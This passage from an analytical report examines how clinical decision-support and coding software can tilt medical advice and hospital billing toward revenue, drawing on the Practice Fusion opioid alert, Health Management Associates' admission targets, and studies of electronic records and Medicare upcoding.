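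Abridge also offers pre-visit summaries that list the chronic conditions "most relevant to each patient". Relevance could mean medical urgency or the effect on a Medicare Advantage risk score, and a doctor reading the list couldn't tell which had determined the order.

Baird and colleagues similarly worry that an alert choosing among treatments with comparable outcomes might show only the options that suit the business, such as a referral to a preferred provider. Many assistants built on language models search a collection of documents and pass only the highest-ranked ones to the model, which gives deployers another way to favour their own services. If a hospital ranks its own referral directory first, the answers will tend to favour its own clinics, even if every document is accurate. The hospital could also instruct the model in plain English to mention its imaging centre first.

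### What vendors charge and promise

How a vendor charges for its tool determines which suggestions earn it money. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, distinguish fees based on use from fees based on results. Scribe vendors may charge a subscription for each user. AI screening for diabetic eye disease has its own billing code, so each use brings in revenue. Vendors of coding software may charge a base fee plus a share of the revenue it adds, which Jain and colleagues warn could encourage upcoding. They think hospital technology budgets are too small to cover what AI developers need to earn, so vendors look for payment elsewhere. Sometimes an outside company sponsors a feature, as a drug company did with Practice Fusion's opioid alert.

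SmarterDx has advertised "results-based pricing" with no upfront cost, where hospitals pay only for findings they approve and bill. Elion, a product directory, lists SmarterDx's pricing as "Contingency". The company now promises an average of $4.5 million in new annual revenue per 10,000 discharges and a 5-to-1 return. If that means five dollars of revenue for each dollar of fees, a hospital pays about $900,000 per 10,000 discharges, or 20 percent of the added revenue.

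At a 20 percent fee, a vendor would earn $156 of the $780 for adding kidney stones to a diabetes bill. It would earn nothing for adding them to a bypass bill or for removing a false code, unless the contract paid for removals separately. Even a vendor that never suggested a false code would have a reason to search hardest where the prices are highest. SmarterDx says the hospital's staff validate every finding before it reaches the bill. That should catch many false codes, but those staff work for the hospital, which keeps the other 80 percent of the added revenue.

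For years, vendors have sold documentation software by claiming that it raises revenue. ChartWise reported that in 2018 each question its software asked doctors at one large health system was worth $1,437 on average. In 2024, SmarterDx promised $2 million per 10,000 discharges, according to HIT Consultant (2024). That is less than half its current figure, though discharges may not be counted the same way in both. Iodine says that clients have captured $3 million to $4 million a month. These claims are advertisements, so they are better evidence of what hospitals want to buy than of what hospitals received.

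Large revenue gains don't show that the codes are false. Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*), and those corrections could account for much of the increase. Some prompts may also help patients. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *The $15M Problem Hidden in Your Charts* (2026) advertised a webinar on diagnoses such as malnutrition and pressure injuries. The advertisement said that each missed or poorly documented case cost hospitals an average of $10,000 and led to longer stays and more readmissions.

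Under a flat subscription, the vendor's income depends less on each code, but the vendor still has to persuade the hospital to renew. Riverside Health, a nine-hospital group in Virginia unconnected with the hypothetical Riverside, uses Abridge's scribe. Among its returning patients, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose, by 4 percentage points at level four and 1 point at level five. An executive said in Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* that this "more than pays for" the scribe, and attributed the change to more complete notes. Abridge would not tell Healthcare Brew what it charges. *Abridge expands into mid-revenue cycle* (Cass, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company launched a tool that reviews documentation and coding before the hospital sends the bill.

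### Tuning after launch

Once a tool is in use, its vendor can measure what each prompt earns. The calculator on SmarterDx's *First stop* page estimates a hospital's return from figures that include how often staff agree with a finding and how much each finding raises the average payment weight of the hospital's patients. A vendor with these figures for each prompt could keep the prompts that earn the most and drop the rest.

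Suppose one prompt suggests a missing malnutrition code worth $1,000, and staff accept it 40 percent of the time, so it brings in an average of $400 each time it appears. Another prompt flags unsupported kidney stone codes. Staff accept it 90 percent of the time, and the hospital loses $780 each time they do, an average loss of $702 per appearance. A product manager who cut the prompts with the lowest revenue would remove the second, although staff agree with it far more often. After a few rounds of cuts, a tool that once suggested changes in both directions would suggest only those that raise revenue, even if no one had decided that it should. Vendors' advertising shows that they track revenue, but not whether they tune their products this way.

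### Intent, and the traces it leaves

A route is deliberate if someone chose a setting because it would bring in money. It is negligent if people could see that revenue might be shaping the advice but did not check how this affected patients. It is unintended if nobody had good reason to suspect a problem. The table gives the most likely category for each route and the evidence an auditor could look for.

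| Route | Most likely intent | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Unintended at first, negligent once the risk is known | Design documents naming the label; scores that track money better than health |
| Billing records | Unintended | Suggestions that follow old prices |
| Threshold | Any of the three | The setting, its change history and the calculation behind it |
| Rules and one-way review | Deliberate or negligent | Lists of rules built, rejected and switched off; counts of codes added and removed |
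| Defaults and wording | Any of the three | Earlier versions of the screen; logs of prompts shown |
| Ranking and instructions | Deliberate for instructions, any for ranking | Ranking settings; the text of the instructions |
| Vendor's fee | Deliberate as a contract, though its effect on advice may not be | Contracts, invoices and sponsorship payments |
| Tuning | Negligent, or deliberate if revenue was the target | Revenue dashboards, test results and release notes |

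The same design choice can move from one category to another over time. Before Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, a developer who used cost as a stand-in for need was following normal practice. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A developer who did the same today without checking the effect on patients could not easily call the result an accident.

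Deliberate choices tend to leave records such as contracts, messages and dated changes to settings, but an unintended bias does not. An auditor who finds no such records could still find evidence of bias in the tool's output. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not be predicting. An auditor could use medical need as the intended outcome and high billing as the other. A pass would be evidence that the tool predicts need better than high billing, but a failure would be inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference in how well the tool predicts the two.

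## Has software steered treatment toward what pays?

The best evidence comes from two American companies that eventually admitted what they had done. Practice Fusion, an electronic records vendor, took money from a drug company to build an alert. Health Management Associates, a hospital chain, used software in its own emergency departments to increase admissions. Researchers have measured how Practice Fusion's alert affected prescribing. The evidence on Health Management Associates is mostly testimony and legal documents, which differ in how much they establish.

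### How Practice Fusion sold an alert

Practice Fusion generally gave its software to medical practices for free, and drug companies paid for some of the alerts inside it. In January 2020 the company accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) in a deal that deferred its prosecution. The sponsor in the case, which the document calls "Pharma Co. X", was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

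Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in autumn 2013. They dropped an early idea to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse. By March 2015 Purdue was worried that average doses of its leading drug were falling, and Practice Fusion's sales staff visited its headquarters with a proposal based on Purdue's "brand objectives". Purdue wanted to reach patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than its own extended-release products but also less profitable for it. Extended-release opioids, also called long-acting opioids, enter the bloodstream slowly. Purdue's leading drug was labeled only for pain severe enough to need round-the-clock treatment when the alternatives were inadequate.

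Practice Fusion's sales staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The account director told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person. The sales staff also offered Purdue a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. After a meeting in September 2015, an internal email reported that Purdue's product managers had no interest in the research and that for them "this was all about marketing."

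Under a contract dated March 1, 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records, or $959,700 in all. According to the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert with Purdue's director of electronic marketing. The marketing director and Practice Fusion's account director, neither of whom was a doctor, then proposed edits meant to increase prescribing. One edit added extended-release opioids to the treatment options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

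The finished product went live on July 6, 2016. It first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient scored four or more twice within three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer pain questionnaire. It then prompted the doctor for a follow-up plan, with nine options listed alphabetically. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" came sixth, after physical therapy and ordinary painkillers. The doctor could choose any option, and nothing on the screen named Purdue or its drugs.

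The menu departed from medical guidance, though it looked neutral. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its opioid guideline two weeks after the contract took effect, and the people designing the alert at both companies read it. For chronic pain, the CDC preferred treatments other than opioids, and it told doctors to start with immediate-release opioids where opioids were necessary. The alert offered extended-release opioids on equal terms with everything else, even for patients who had never taken an opioid, whose pain was not severe, or who had only complained of two separate short-term pains within three months.

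The designers took most of the menu from a medical journal article on opioid abuse, but they added opioids and left out all of the article's suggestions for preventing misuse. The article therefore shows roughly what the menu would have contained without the sponsor, which makes this an unusually clear case of advice being changed for profit.

In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits and that prescribing had shifted toward extended-release opioids. It also reported that these drugs were the least effective of the treatments compared, with only 39 percent of patients on them having less pain afterwards. A Purdue lawyer considered pausing the programme, but it continued. The materials Practice Fusion supplied for Purdue's legal review did not explain the programme's commercial purpose. The alert ran until spring 2019 and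 appeared about 230 million times.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes the resolution as the first criminal action against an electronic records vendor. Just over $26 million of the total was for the criminal case, and about $118.6 million settled civil claims. Those claims included thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements about whether the software met federal standards, so the $145 million covered more than the opioid alert. Practice Fusion admitted only the conduct in the criminal case. The deal also required an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored alert.

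### What the alert did to prescribing

Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This doesn't prove that the alerts caused the difference, because doctors who treat more people in pain would see more alerts anyway.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, made a better comparison. They identified each doctor's software from the records of a federal programme that paid doctors to adopt electronic records. Of the 57,138 doctors in their sample, 5,401 used Practice Fusion. The others worked in the same areas and specialties but used other vendors' software. Li and Zhou linked these doctors to their Medicare prescriptions from 2013 to 2021. The table shows the average number of long-acting opioid claims per doctor per year.

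| | 2013–2015, before the alert | 2016–2018, alert running | 2019–2021, mostly after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Both groups cut back as regulators tightened the rules on opioids, but Practice Fusion users cut back less. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

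(13.7 − 16.2) − (13.9 − 17.5) = 1.1 claims a year while the alert ran

(9.5 − 16.2) − (8.7 − 17.5) = 2.1 claims a year afterwards

In their full estimates, Li and Zhou also adjust for each doctor's usual level of prescribing, trends in each area and the mix of patients. They find 5.9 percent more long-acting opioid claims while the alert ran, or about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year, and 11.6 percent more after its removal. These doctors' prescribing was falling throughout, so both increases are relative to what they would otherwise have prescribed. The extra prescriptions cost Medicare about $2 million a year in this sample while the alert ran.

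Several checks support the claim that the alert was the cause. The alert did not promote short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics, and prescriptions for them did not rise among Practice Fusion users. A database of 43 million privately insured people shows a similar pattern. In areas where Practice Fusion had 1 percent more users, spending on Purdue's drugs was 0.15 percent higher while the alert ran and 0.53 percent higher afterwards. This comparison is between areas because the database does not identify the doctor who wrote each prescription. Areas with more users also had more Medicare patients in treatment for opioid addiction in 2020 and 2021, but Li and Zhou had no earlier figures for comparison and treat this as a correlation.

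They also report that the effect was largest, at 18.1 percent, among doctors who had written no long-acting opioid claims in 2015, and disappeared among those who had written about three such claims. The 18.1 percent figure is probably too high, because a doctor who starts at zero can't cut back, while the comparison group as a whole was cutting back. The regression they report has no separate term to allow for this.

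### Why the gap outlasted the alert

Li and Zhou think that repeated alerts changed doctors' habits. A simpler explanation is that patients who started on an addictive drug while the alert was live kept asking for it. To test this, they counted how many patients received long-acting opioids from each doctor. Practice Fusion users treated 2.8 percent more such patients than expected while the alert ran and 4.3 percent more afterwards, with no clear change in the supply per patient. This rules out higher doses as the main cause, but it doesn't fully rule out returning patients, because someone who started the drug in 2018 and still took it in 2020 would add to the number of patients without raising the supply per patient.

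The check on doctors who moved is more convincing, because a doctor in a new city mostly sees new patients. Among doctors who moved to another city after 2019, Practice Fusion users still had 13.9 percent more long-acting opioid claims than expected, though this estimate is imprecise. Among those who changed their main affiliation, the figure was 15.3 percent. Some of the prescriptions in these samples date from before the move, so the test doesn't fully exclude old patients. But the private insurance data also show higher spending on first-time users after 2019, which can't come from old patients.

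Li and Zhou's best-known estimate, that changed habits account for 54 percent of the alert's effect between 2016 and 2018, is probably their least reliable. In their basic regression, the alert raised long-acting opioids' share of each doctor's claims by 0.012 percentage points in 2016, a further 0.011 in 2017 and another 0.012 in 2018. They treat the 2016 rise as the alert's direct effect, which recurs every year, and the later additions as habit. The 54 percent comes from a machine-learning version that lets the effect vary between doctors.

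However, the alert went live in July 2016, so the 2016 figure covers only half a year of alerts. If a full year would have had twice the effect, the direct effect was 0.024 points a year. That would explain all of the 2017 effect of 0.023 and leave about 0.011 of the 2018 effect of 0.035 for habit. By this rough arithmetic, habit accounts for about a seventh of the effect over the three years. The gap after 2019 is better evidence of habit because the alert was no longer there, but the 54 percent doesn't cover those years.

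The programme also recorded which software doctors adopted between 2011 and 2015, not what they were using in 2018 or 2021, so some doctors may be in the wrong group. Only about 0.3 percent of doctors a year moved to another vendor, and 0.08 percent moved to Practice Fusion. Any misclassified doctors would make the groups look more alike, so this problem is more likely to hide part of the effect than to create it.

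The gap could also have persisted for reasons unrelated to the alert, but they would have to apply to long-acting opioids in particular. Free software may have appealed to small practices, for example, which may have faced less pressure than hospital-owned clinics to cut opioids, but doctors under less pressure should have prescribed relatively more of every opioid. Practice Fusion users shifted toward long-acting opioids, which in 2019–2021 still made up a larger share of their opioid claims than expected, by 0.34 percentage points.

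A harder objection to answer is that Li and Zhou have only three years of data from before the alert. They tested whether the result would hold if the two groups had later drifted apart for other reasons. It stays significant at the 5 percent level if that drift was up to three-quarters of the largest year-to-year movement before 2016, but not if it was as large as that movement. The evidence that the alert raised prescribing is good, but the exact percentages are less certain.

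### What reduced the lasting effect

State opioid rules did little. The effect after removal was 9.2 percent in states that limited how many days' supply a doctor could prescribe, and 13.3 percent in states that had a comprehensive prescription monitoring programme by 2018. Li and Zhou point out that most of the limits applied only to short-term pain. A monitoring programme shows the doctor what a patient has already received, but it leaves the decision to the doctor, who may believe the prescription is necessary. Many of these databases were also separate from the electronic record, so checking them took extra effort.

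Publicity appears to have helped more. Li and Zhou divided the states by how often people searched Google for "Practice Fusion" in 2020 and 2021, after the settlement became public. The lasting effect was about 22 percent in states with fewer searches and about 9 percent in states with more. This suggests that doctors corrected themselves once they learned a sponsor had shaped the alert.

Search volume is a crude measure of awareness, though. National searches for the company did not jump when the Justice Department announced the settlement, and some people who typed its name were probably looking for the login page. States with many searches may also differ in other ways. Directly notifying a random half of the affected doctors would have tested the idea properly. Even so, the finding suggests that vendors should not only remove a biased prompt but also tell the doctors who used it.

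### Admission targets at Health Management Associates

Health Management Associates (HMA) owned about 70 hospitals in 15 states, mostly in rural areas. The hospitals themselves earned more when they admitted emergency patients, so no outside sponsor was needed to create the incentive. Medicare pays on average at least three times as much for an inpatient admission as for outpatient care, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Physician Groups Pay Over $33 Million to Resolve Claims*.

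The case began with lawsuits that whistleblowers filed from 2009 onward. The government joined eight of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Intervenes in Lawsuits Against Health Management Associates Inc. Hospital Chain*. Those suits alleged that executives pressed emergency doctors to admit patients who could have gone home or stayed briefly for observation. Two of the whistleblowers, Thomas Mason and Steven Folstad, ran a practice that staffed two Health Management Associates (HMA) emergency departments in North Carolina. They alleged that HMA dropped the practice because they resisted the pressure, and gave the contract to EmCare, a large staffing company.

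The claim that software ordered tests comes mainly from television. CBS News' *Hospitals* (2012), the transcript of a *60 Minutes* broadcast, reported that HMA had installed a program called Pro-MED in all its emergency rooms. Jeff Hamby, a former HMA doctor in Arkansas, said the program ordered a fixed set of tests as soon as staff entered a patient's age and main reason for the visit. Scott Rankin, who had worked at an HMA hospital in Pennsylvania, said this happened before the doctor saw the patient. Hamby also said that when he tried to send a patient home, a warning appeared that the patient met the criteria for admission, with an option to override them.

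The producers told the Association of Health Care Journalists that they had spoken to more than 100 current and former employees and read thousands of pages of documents. Two of their witnesses, Hamby and HMA's former compliance director, Paul Meyer, had a stake in the outcome because they were suing the company for wrongful dismissal.

HMA denied the allegations and said medical experts had designed and approved Pro-MED to improve care. It had stopped using the program by the time of the broadcast. Alan Levine, an executive, told CBS that HMA set no quotas. When the reporter showed him a doctor's scorecard with an admission goal of 20 percent, he said it had not come from the company. Health News Florida's *Hospital chain displays data defense against "60 Minutes"* described figures that HMA released from an outside analytics firm. According to those figures, admissions through HMA's emergency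 departments had stayed at about 13 percent from January 2008 to June 2011, and its rate of one-day stays was close to the national average. After the broadcast, Fierce Healthcare's *HMA disputes admissions 'quotas' in 60 Minutes investigation* reported that Levine complained 60 Minutes had ignored Medicare's own pressure on hospitals over admissions and observation.

Six years later, in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2018), HMA admitted that from September 2008 its executives had set admission targets "solely to increase HMA revenue". Hospitals had to admit 15 to 20 percent of all emergency patients and 50 percent of those aged 65 or over. At the hospital in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where the usual rate had been 10 to 13 percent, the target was 20 percent.

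HMA also admitted how it had used what the agreement calls "a customized software program". The program compared patients with preset criteria for admission and recorded each time a doctor overrode the result. Managers received daily reports on every emergency doctor, along with scorecards that showed missed targets in red. Some hospitals gave failing grades to doctors who overrode the software too often, and some administrators threatened to fire doctors who admitted too few patients. At certain hospitals, HMA paid EmCare to give bonuses to doctors who met the targets for overrides and for calls to patients' own doctors. Some hospitals temporarily removed the observation option from their admission forms.

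These acknowledgments contradict Levine's denial, but HMA's figures for hospital admissions may still have been correct. Many doctors resisted the targets, and other hospitals were moving patients from admission to observation during those years, so HMA's admission rate could have stayed flat even if the targets led to some extra admissions. HMA accepted only that some patients were admitted without medical need "in certain instances", and it gave no number. The case is therefore strong evidence that the company tried to raise admissions, but it doesn't reliably show how much treatment changed.

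The total in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Charlotte Area Hospitals Among $260 Million Global Settlement* covers much more than software. About $62.5 million resolved the claims about unnecessary admissions, which were limited to patients aged 65 or over who stayed two days or less and fell into one of 18 diagnosis groups. Another $12 million resolved claims about inflated emergency department charges. Criminal penalties came to about $37.6 million, including a fine for the Carlisle subsidiary, which agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. More than half of the total resolved other claims, such as alleged payments to doctors for referrals.

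The civil settlement does not cover automatic test ordering, and HMA continued to deny whatever it had not specifically admitted. The evidence for automatic ordering still comes from the doctors who spoke to CBS and from the broadcasters' other sources. Even if their account is accurate, early testing isn't necessarily wrong. An emergency department might reasonably order a heart tracing for every older patient with chest pain before a doctor is free. To show that revenue drove the orders, someone would need to know how HMA chose the tests and whether it added profitable ones without medical justification.

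EmCare paid $29.6 million in 2017 to resolve allegations that it took payments for recommending admissions. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced a $3.46 million settlement with Gary Newsome, HMA's former chief executive.

### A sponsor's money and a hospital's own

The two companies influenced doctors differently. Practice Fusion's users earned nothing from the extra opioid prescriptions and did not know that Purdue had paid for the alert. A single line in a menu changed what some of them prescribed, and the effect on each doctor was so small that few would have noticed it. HMA's doctors knew what their managers wanted. The software gave managers an official answer to compare with each doctor's decision and a count of how often the doctor disagreed. Doctors could still refuse a prompt, but HMA used threats and bonuses to discourage them, so these documents don't show what effect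 the software would have had alone.

A sponsor that pays to influence software also leaves evidence that a hospital configuring its own software may not. Purdue's payment required a contract, a sales pitch and an estimate of the return, and paying someone to recommend a drug that federal programmes cover can violate the Anti-Kickback Statute. A hospital can set its software to favour its own services without paying anyone. At HMA, the kickback claims over admissions concerned the contracts and bonuses that went to EmCare and its doctors, not the software's settings.

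Neither case shows how common such software is, because the share that investigators catch is unknown. Suppose that hospitals use 1,000 advisory tools. There would be two prosecutions if 10 of the tools improperly favoured revenue and investigators caught one in five, but also if 200 did and investigators caught one in a hundred.

The cases that come to light are also unlikely to be typical. Practice Fusion's staff discussed prescriptions and profit in emails, and HMA's managers put admission targets on scorecards. A company that set an alert threshold slightly low and wrote nothing down would be much harder to prosecute. Companies often settle these cases, so no court decides what happened. The Justice Department alleged that drug companies had helped design Practice Fusion's thirteen other sponsored alerts, but the settlement left those allegations unproven.

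Other claims are at an earlier stage. Arnold & Porter's *"Upcoding" in the Code* (2024), a law firm's note, describes a whistleblower suit against Homecare Homebase, which sells software to home-care agencies. The suit alleges that the software prompted agencies to raise the number of treatments they listed as necessary. In 2024 a federal court in New Jersey declined to dismiss the case because the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The court did not decide whether they were true.

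## Did electronic records inflate hospital bills or make them more complete?

Prosecutors could show what Practice Fusion and HMA intended because both companies left written evidence. Most hospitals that bought electronic records left only their bills as evidence, so researchers had to look for patterns across thousands of hospitals as the software spread. The HITECH Act, a 2009 US law, provided $27 billion to promote adoption, and many hospitals had started earlier because they expected subsidies. In the data that Gowrisankaran and colleagues assembled, the share of hospitals with software for entering orders or supporting decisions rose from 54 percent in 2006 to 92 percent in 2010. The average payment weight of a Medicare admission rose from 1.34 to 1.46 over the same years.

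In 2012 reporters at the Center for Public Integrity and the New York Times found that hospitals with electronic records billed Medicare significantly more than those with paper records, according to KFF Health News' *Study*. That September the US health secretary and attorney general warned that some providers seemed to be using the software to exploit the payment system, for instance by copying text between records. The American Hospital Association (2012) questioned in reply "any suggestion that more accurate documentation and coding equates to fraud".

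Both sides could point to the same software features. When a doctor admits a returning patient, the software lists the patient's earlier diagnoses, and the doctor ticks those that still apply. A doctor using paper might write only "angina", but the software offers a menu of precise codes. These features help doctors record real conditions, but they also make it easy to carry forward a condition that has gone away. Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems* gives the example of a template for tuberculosis that also includes heart disease. Unless the doctor deletes the heart disease, the patient appears to have both conditions. The hospital's claim looks the same whether the heart disease is real or came from the template.

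### Comparing adopters with other hospitals

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 393 hospitals that adopted a basic electronic record between 2008 and 2010 with 782 that did not. The Hospitalist's *EHR use hasn’t sent Medicare payments soaring* reports that payment per discharge grew by $849 at the adopters and $945 at the other hospitals, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.673). Adoption had no significant link with recorded severity either. University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don’t increase Medicare fraud, study finds* (2014) adds that the result was the same for hospitals with more reason to raise their codes, such as for-profit ones. The results fitted Adler-Milstein's expectations better than Jha's. He had not been surprised by the press reports, while she had doubted that software would add much, because hospitals already worked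 hard to maximise their billing.

Adler-Milstein and Jha acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, in a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Do EHRs increase upcoding* (2014). Adopters were more likely to be large teaching hospitals, which already invested in coding, and software might have made more difference at a hospital with poor coding.

The estimate is also imprecise. The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about $540 less per discharge at the adopters to about $350 more. Medicare patients had 17.8 million discharges in 2010, so an extra $350 on each would have cost about $6 billion. The study is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed one of a billion dollars a year.

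A 2014 working paper by B. Li also compared hospitals before and after they adopted electronic records, but it measured the share of patients placed in the best-paid group for their condition, known as the top code. Coding affects this share more directly than it affects average payment. But as Gowrisankaran and colleagues point out, this measure still can't separate upcoding from complete coding.

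### A reform that changed both the reward and the effort

Their own study used a change in Medicare's rules. In October 2007, Medicare redrew its payment groups, which increased how much a hospital gained from recording a complication, by a lot for some conditions and by little for others.

The reform also made complications harder to document. Medicare expanded the list of qualifying conditions from 3,326 to 4,922, but the new ones were much narrower. A chronic disease had usually been enough, but now the doctor generally had to document a new acute illness or an acute flare-up of an old one. Among patients admitted in 2006, 78 percent had a complication under the old rules, but only 40 percent would have had one under the new rules.

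If hospitals were upcoding for money, top codes should have increased most where the financial reward grew most, especially at hospitals whose software made upcoding easier. If the software was instead saving effort, top codes should have increased where it saved the most effort. Gowrisankaran and colleagues expected this to be among medical patients (those admitted without surgery). These patients' doctors write daily notes on every condition that affects treatment, while surgeons concentrate on documenting the operation. Almost everything on Medicare's list is a condition, so if a surgeon never mentions a patient's kidney disease, the software can't code it.

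The study used all Medicare inpatient claims from 2006 and from 2008 to 2010, at about 3,300 hospitals. It kept only the conditions that Medicare defined the same way and split by severity both before and after the reform, which covered about a fifth of patients. It tracked the share of top codes for each condition at each hospital over time, so a hospital that always had sicker patients would not distort the result.

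Top codes fell everywhere because the rules were stricter. They fell from 72.3 to 29.4 percent at hospitals that had electronic records in 2006, and from 72.5 to 28.0 percent at the others. The difference between the two changes is

(29.4 − 72.3) − (28.0 − 72.5) = 1.6 percentage points

The table compares the two explanations with the fuller estimates, which adjust for hospital size and other characteristics.

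| Where top codes might rise | If hospitals upcode for money | If software saves effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions where the reward grew | Yes, most of all with electronic records | No | No clear rise |
| Medical patients at hospitals with electronic records | Yes | Yes | Up 1.01 points at early adopters |
| Surgical patients at the same hospitals | Yes | Little or none | No significant change |

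Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that the software made coding more complete and did not inflate bills. An earlier draft, *Does Hospital Electronic Medical Record Adoption Lead To Upcoding* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016), supports this with the finding that hospitals with electronic records also recorded more severe diagnoses in some payment groups where these added nothing to the bill.

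The contrast between medical and surgical patients is weaker evidence than it seems, because a surgeon who skips the menus will add fewer false conditions as well as fewer true ones. The better test is whether hospitals with electronic records used top codes more when those codes paid more, but that estimate is very imprecise. If the reward for a top code rose by 0.1 of a payment weight, or about $635, the estimate implies that top codes for medical patients would rise 2.75 points more at hospitals with electronic records than at others, with a 95 percent interval of −1.7 to 7.2 points. The test could therefore have missed a payment response several times as large as the 1.01 points in the main result.

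In a later version of the paper, *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) found that before the 2007 reform hospitals used top codes slightly more where those codes paid more. Dafny had found the same kind of response to the price changes of 1988. The link disappeared after the reform, which Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin explain by saying that documentation had become harder, so effort mattered more. If so, software that removes the effort could make coding follow revenue again.

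Gowrisankaran and colleagues also estimated what the more complete coding cost Medicare. The sample included 1.28 million medical patients a year at early adopters. A top code added 1.19 to the payment weight on average, and each unit of weight was worth $6,349, so the annual cost was

1.28 million × 1.01% × 1.19 × $6,349 = $97.7 million

Extending this to all payment groups gives $448 million, and extending it to all hospitals that had electronic records by 2016 gives $689.6 million, or 0.47 percent of Medicare's hospital claims. Most of the final figure therefore depends on the assumption that patients and hospitals outside the sample responded in the same way.

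### What the recovery audits found

Medicare's Recovery Audit Program checked some claims against patients' charts. It began as a pilot in six states in 2005 and went nationwide in 2010. Private firms reviewed claims by hand after Medicare had paid them, and earned a contingency fee for the errors they found (Shi, 2021).

Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022), in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, studied hospitals in Arizona, Florida, Kentucky and Maryland from 2004 to 2013. They looked at the software that doctors use to order drugs and tests, which can also fill charts from templates and copy earlier notes. Medicare's audits reached these states at different times, so the researchers could compare hospitals that used the software with and without audits. Hospitals reported more complex patients after adopting the software, which the researchers estimated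 cost Medicare an extra $1 billion a year. The increase was smaller where the audits were running.

*Reducing Healthcare Costs* (C. T. Bauer College of Business, 2021) reports that the researchers also used a freedom of information request to learn what each audit firm could detect. The firms that had learned to recognise templates, copied text and cloned records reduced the increase most. This is the best evidence that some of the extra codes were false, since true, well-documented codes should survive an audit. It doesn't show that hospitals meant to overbill, because a doctor in a hurry can leave a template unedited. The audits may also have led some hospitals to stop billing for real conditions that they feared they couldn't defend.

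According to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*, Joiner and Lin (2025) analysed 3.5 million audits from 2009 to 2015, covering about 70 percent of US hospitals, for *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* Underpayments were 11.7 percent lower at hospitals with advanced electronic records, while overpayments were no higher. Joiner and Lin take this as evidence that the software improved coding.

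The audits could miss some of the relevant errors because an auditor checks whether the record supports the bill. The US Senate Special Committee on Aging gives the example of a bill for diabetes treatment when nothing in the patient's record shows diabetes. But if a template adds heart disease to the chart, the chart supports the bill, and the auditor has to notice that the text came from a template. Ganju and colleagues' results suggest that some firms could do this much better than others. Joiner and Lin's finding therefore covers only the overpayments that auditors recognised.

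Firms that earn a fee for each error also have a reason to pick claims likely to contain one, so the audited claims were probably not typical. Many disputes in these audits were not about codes. Shi found that the programme saved money by reducing unnecessary care. If many overpayments were for care that patients didn't need, a moderate rise in false codes could be hard to see in the total.

### Why the studies disagree

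The studies disagree more about why the software added to bills than about how much it added. Dividing the annual estimates by the 17.8 million Medicare discharges in 2010 gives a rough comparison.

| Study | Software | What it measured | Extra payment per discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler-Milstein and Jha | Basic electronic record | Payment and severity | −$96 (about −$540 to +$350) |
| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | Order entry or decision support | Share of top codes | About $39 |
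| Ganju and colleagues | Order entry | Reported complexity | About $56 |
| Joiner and Lin | Order entry | Errors found by auditors | No estimate |

An effect of $39 or $56 is well within the range that Adler-Milstein and Jha could not rule out, so their null result does not contradict the two later studies, whose estimates are close to each other. Ganju and colleagues attribute the extra billing to overstated complexity because audits reduced that billing. Gowrisankaran and colleagues attribute it to better records because it wasn't larger where the financial reward was larger. Both could be partly right, since a menu can prompt a doctor to record a real condition for one patient, while a template can add a false condition to another patient's record.

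The 2007 reform complicates any study that spans it, including the one by Ganju and colleagues. *Regulated Revenues and Hospital Behavior* (Gross, Sacarny and colleagues, 2021) found that the reform caused large and lasting changes in what Medicare paid different hospitals. If a hospital bought software around the time the reform moved its usual patients into better-paid groups, a study could wrongly attribute the reform's effect to the software.

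All of these studies cover patients admitted to hospital, but much of the original complaint was about outpatient care. Center for Public Integrity's *Cracking the Codes* (2013) found some of the steepest increases in emergency rooms, where hospitals could set their own rules for billing outpatient visits and Medicare seldom audited the results. The inpatient studies can't rule out upcoding there.

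They also describe an early period. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, found signs that upcoding in five states increased between 2014 and 2019. Nearly every hospital had electronic records by then, leaving few without them for comparison, so it is hard to trace the increase to software.

### Fewer missed codes, but no fewer wrong ones

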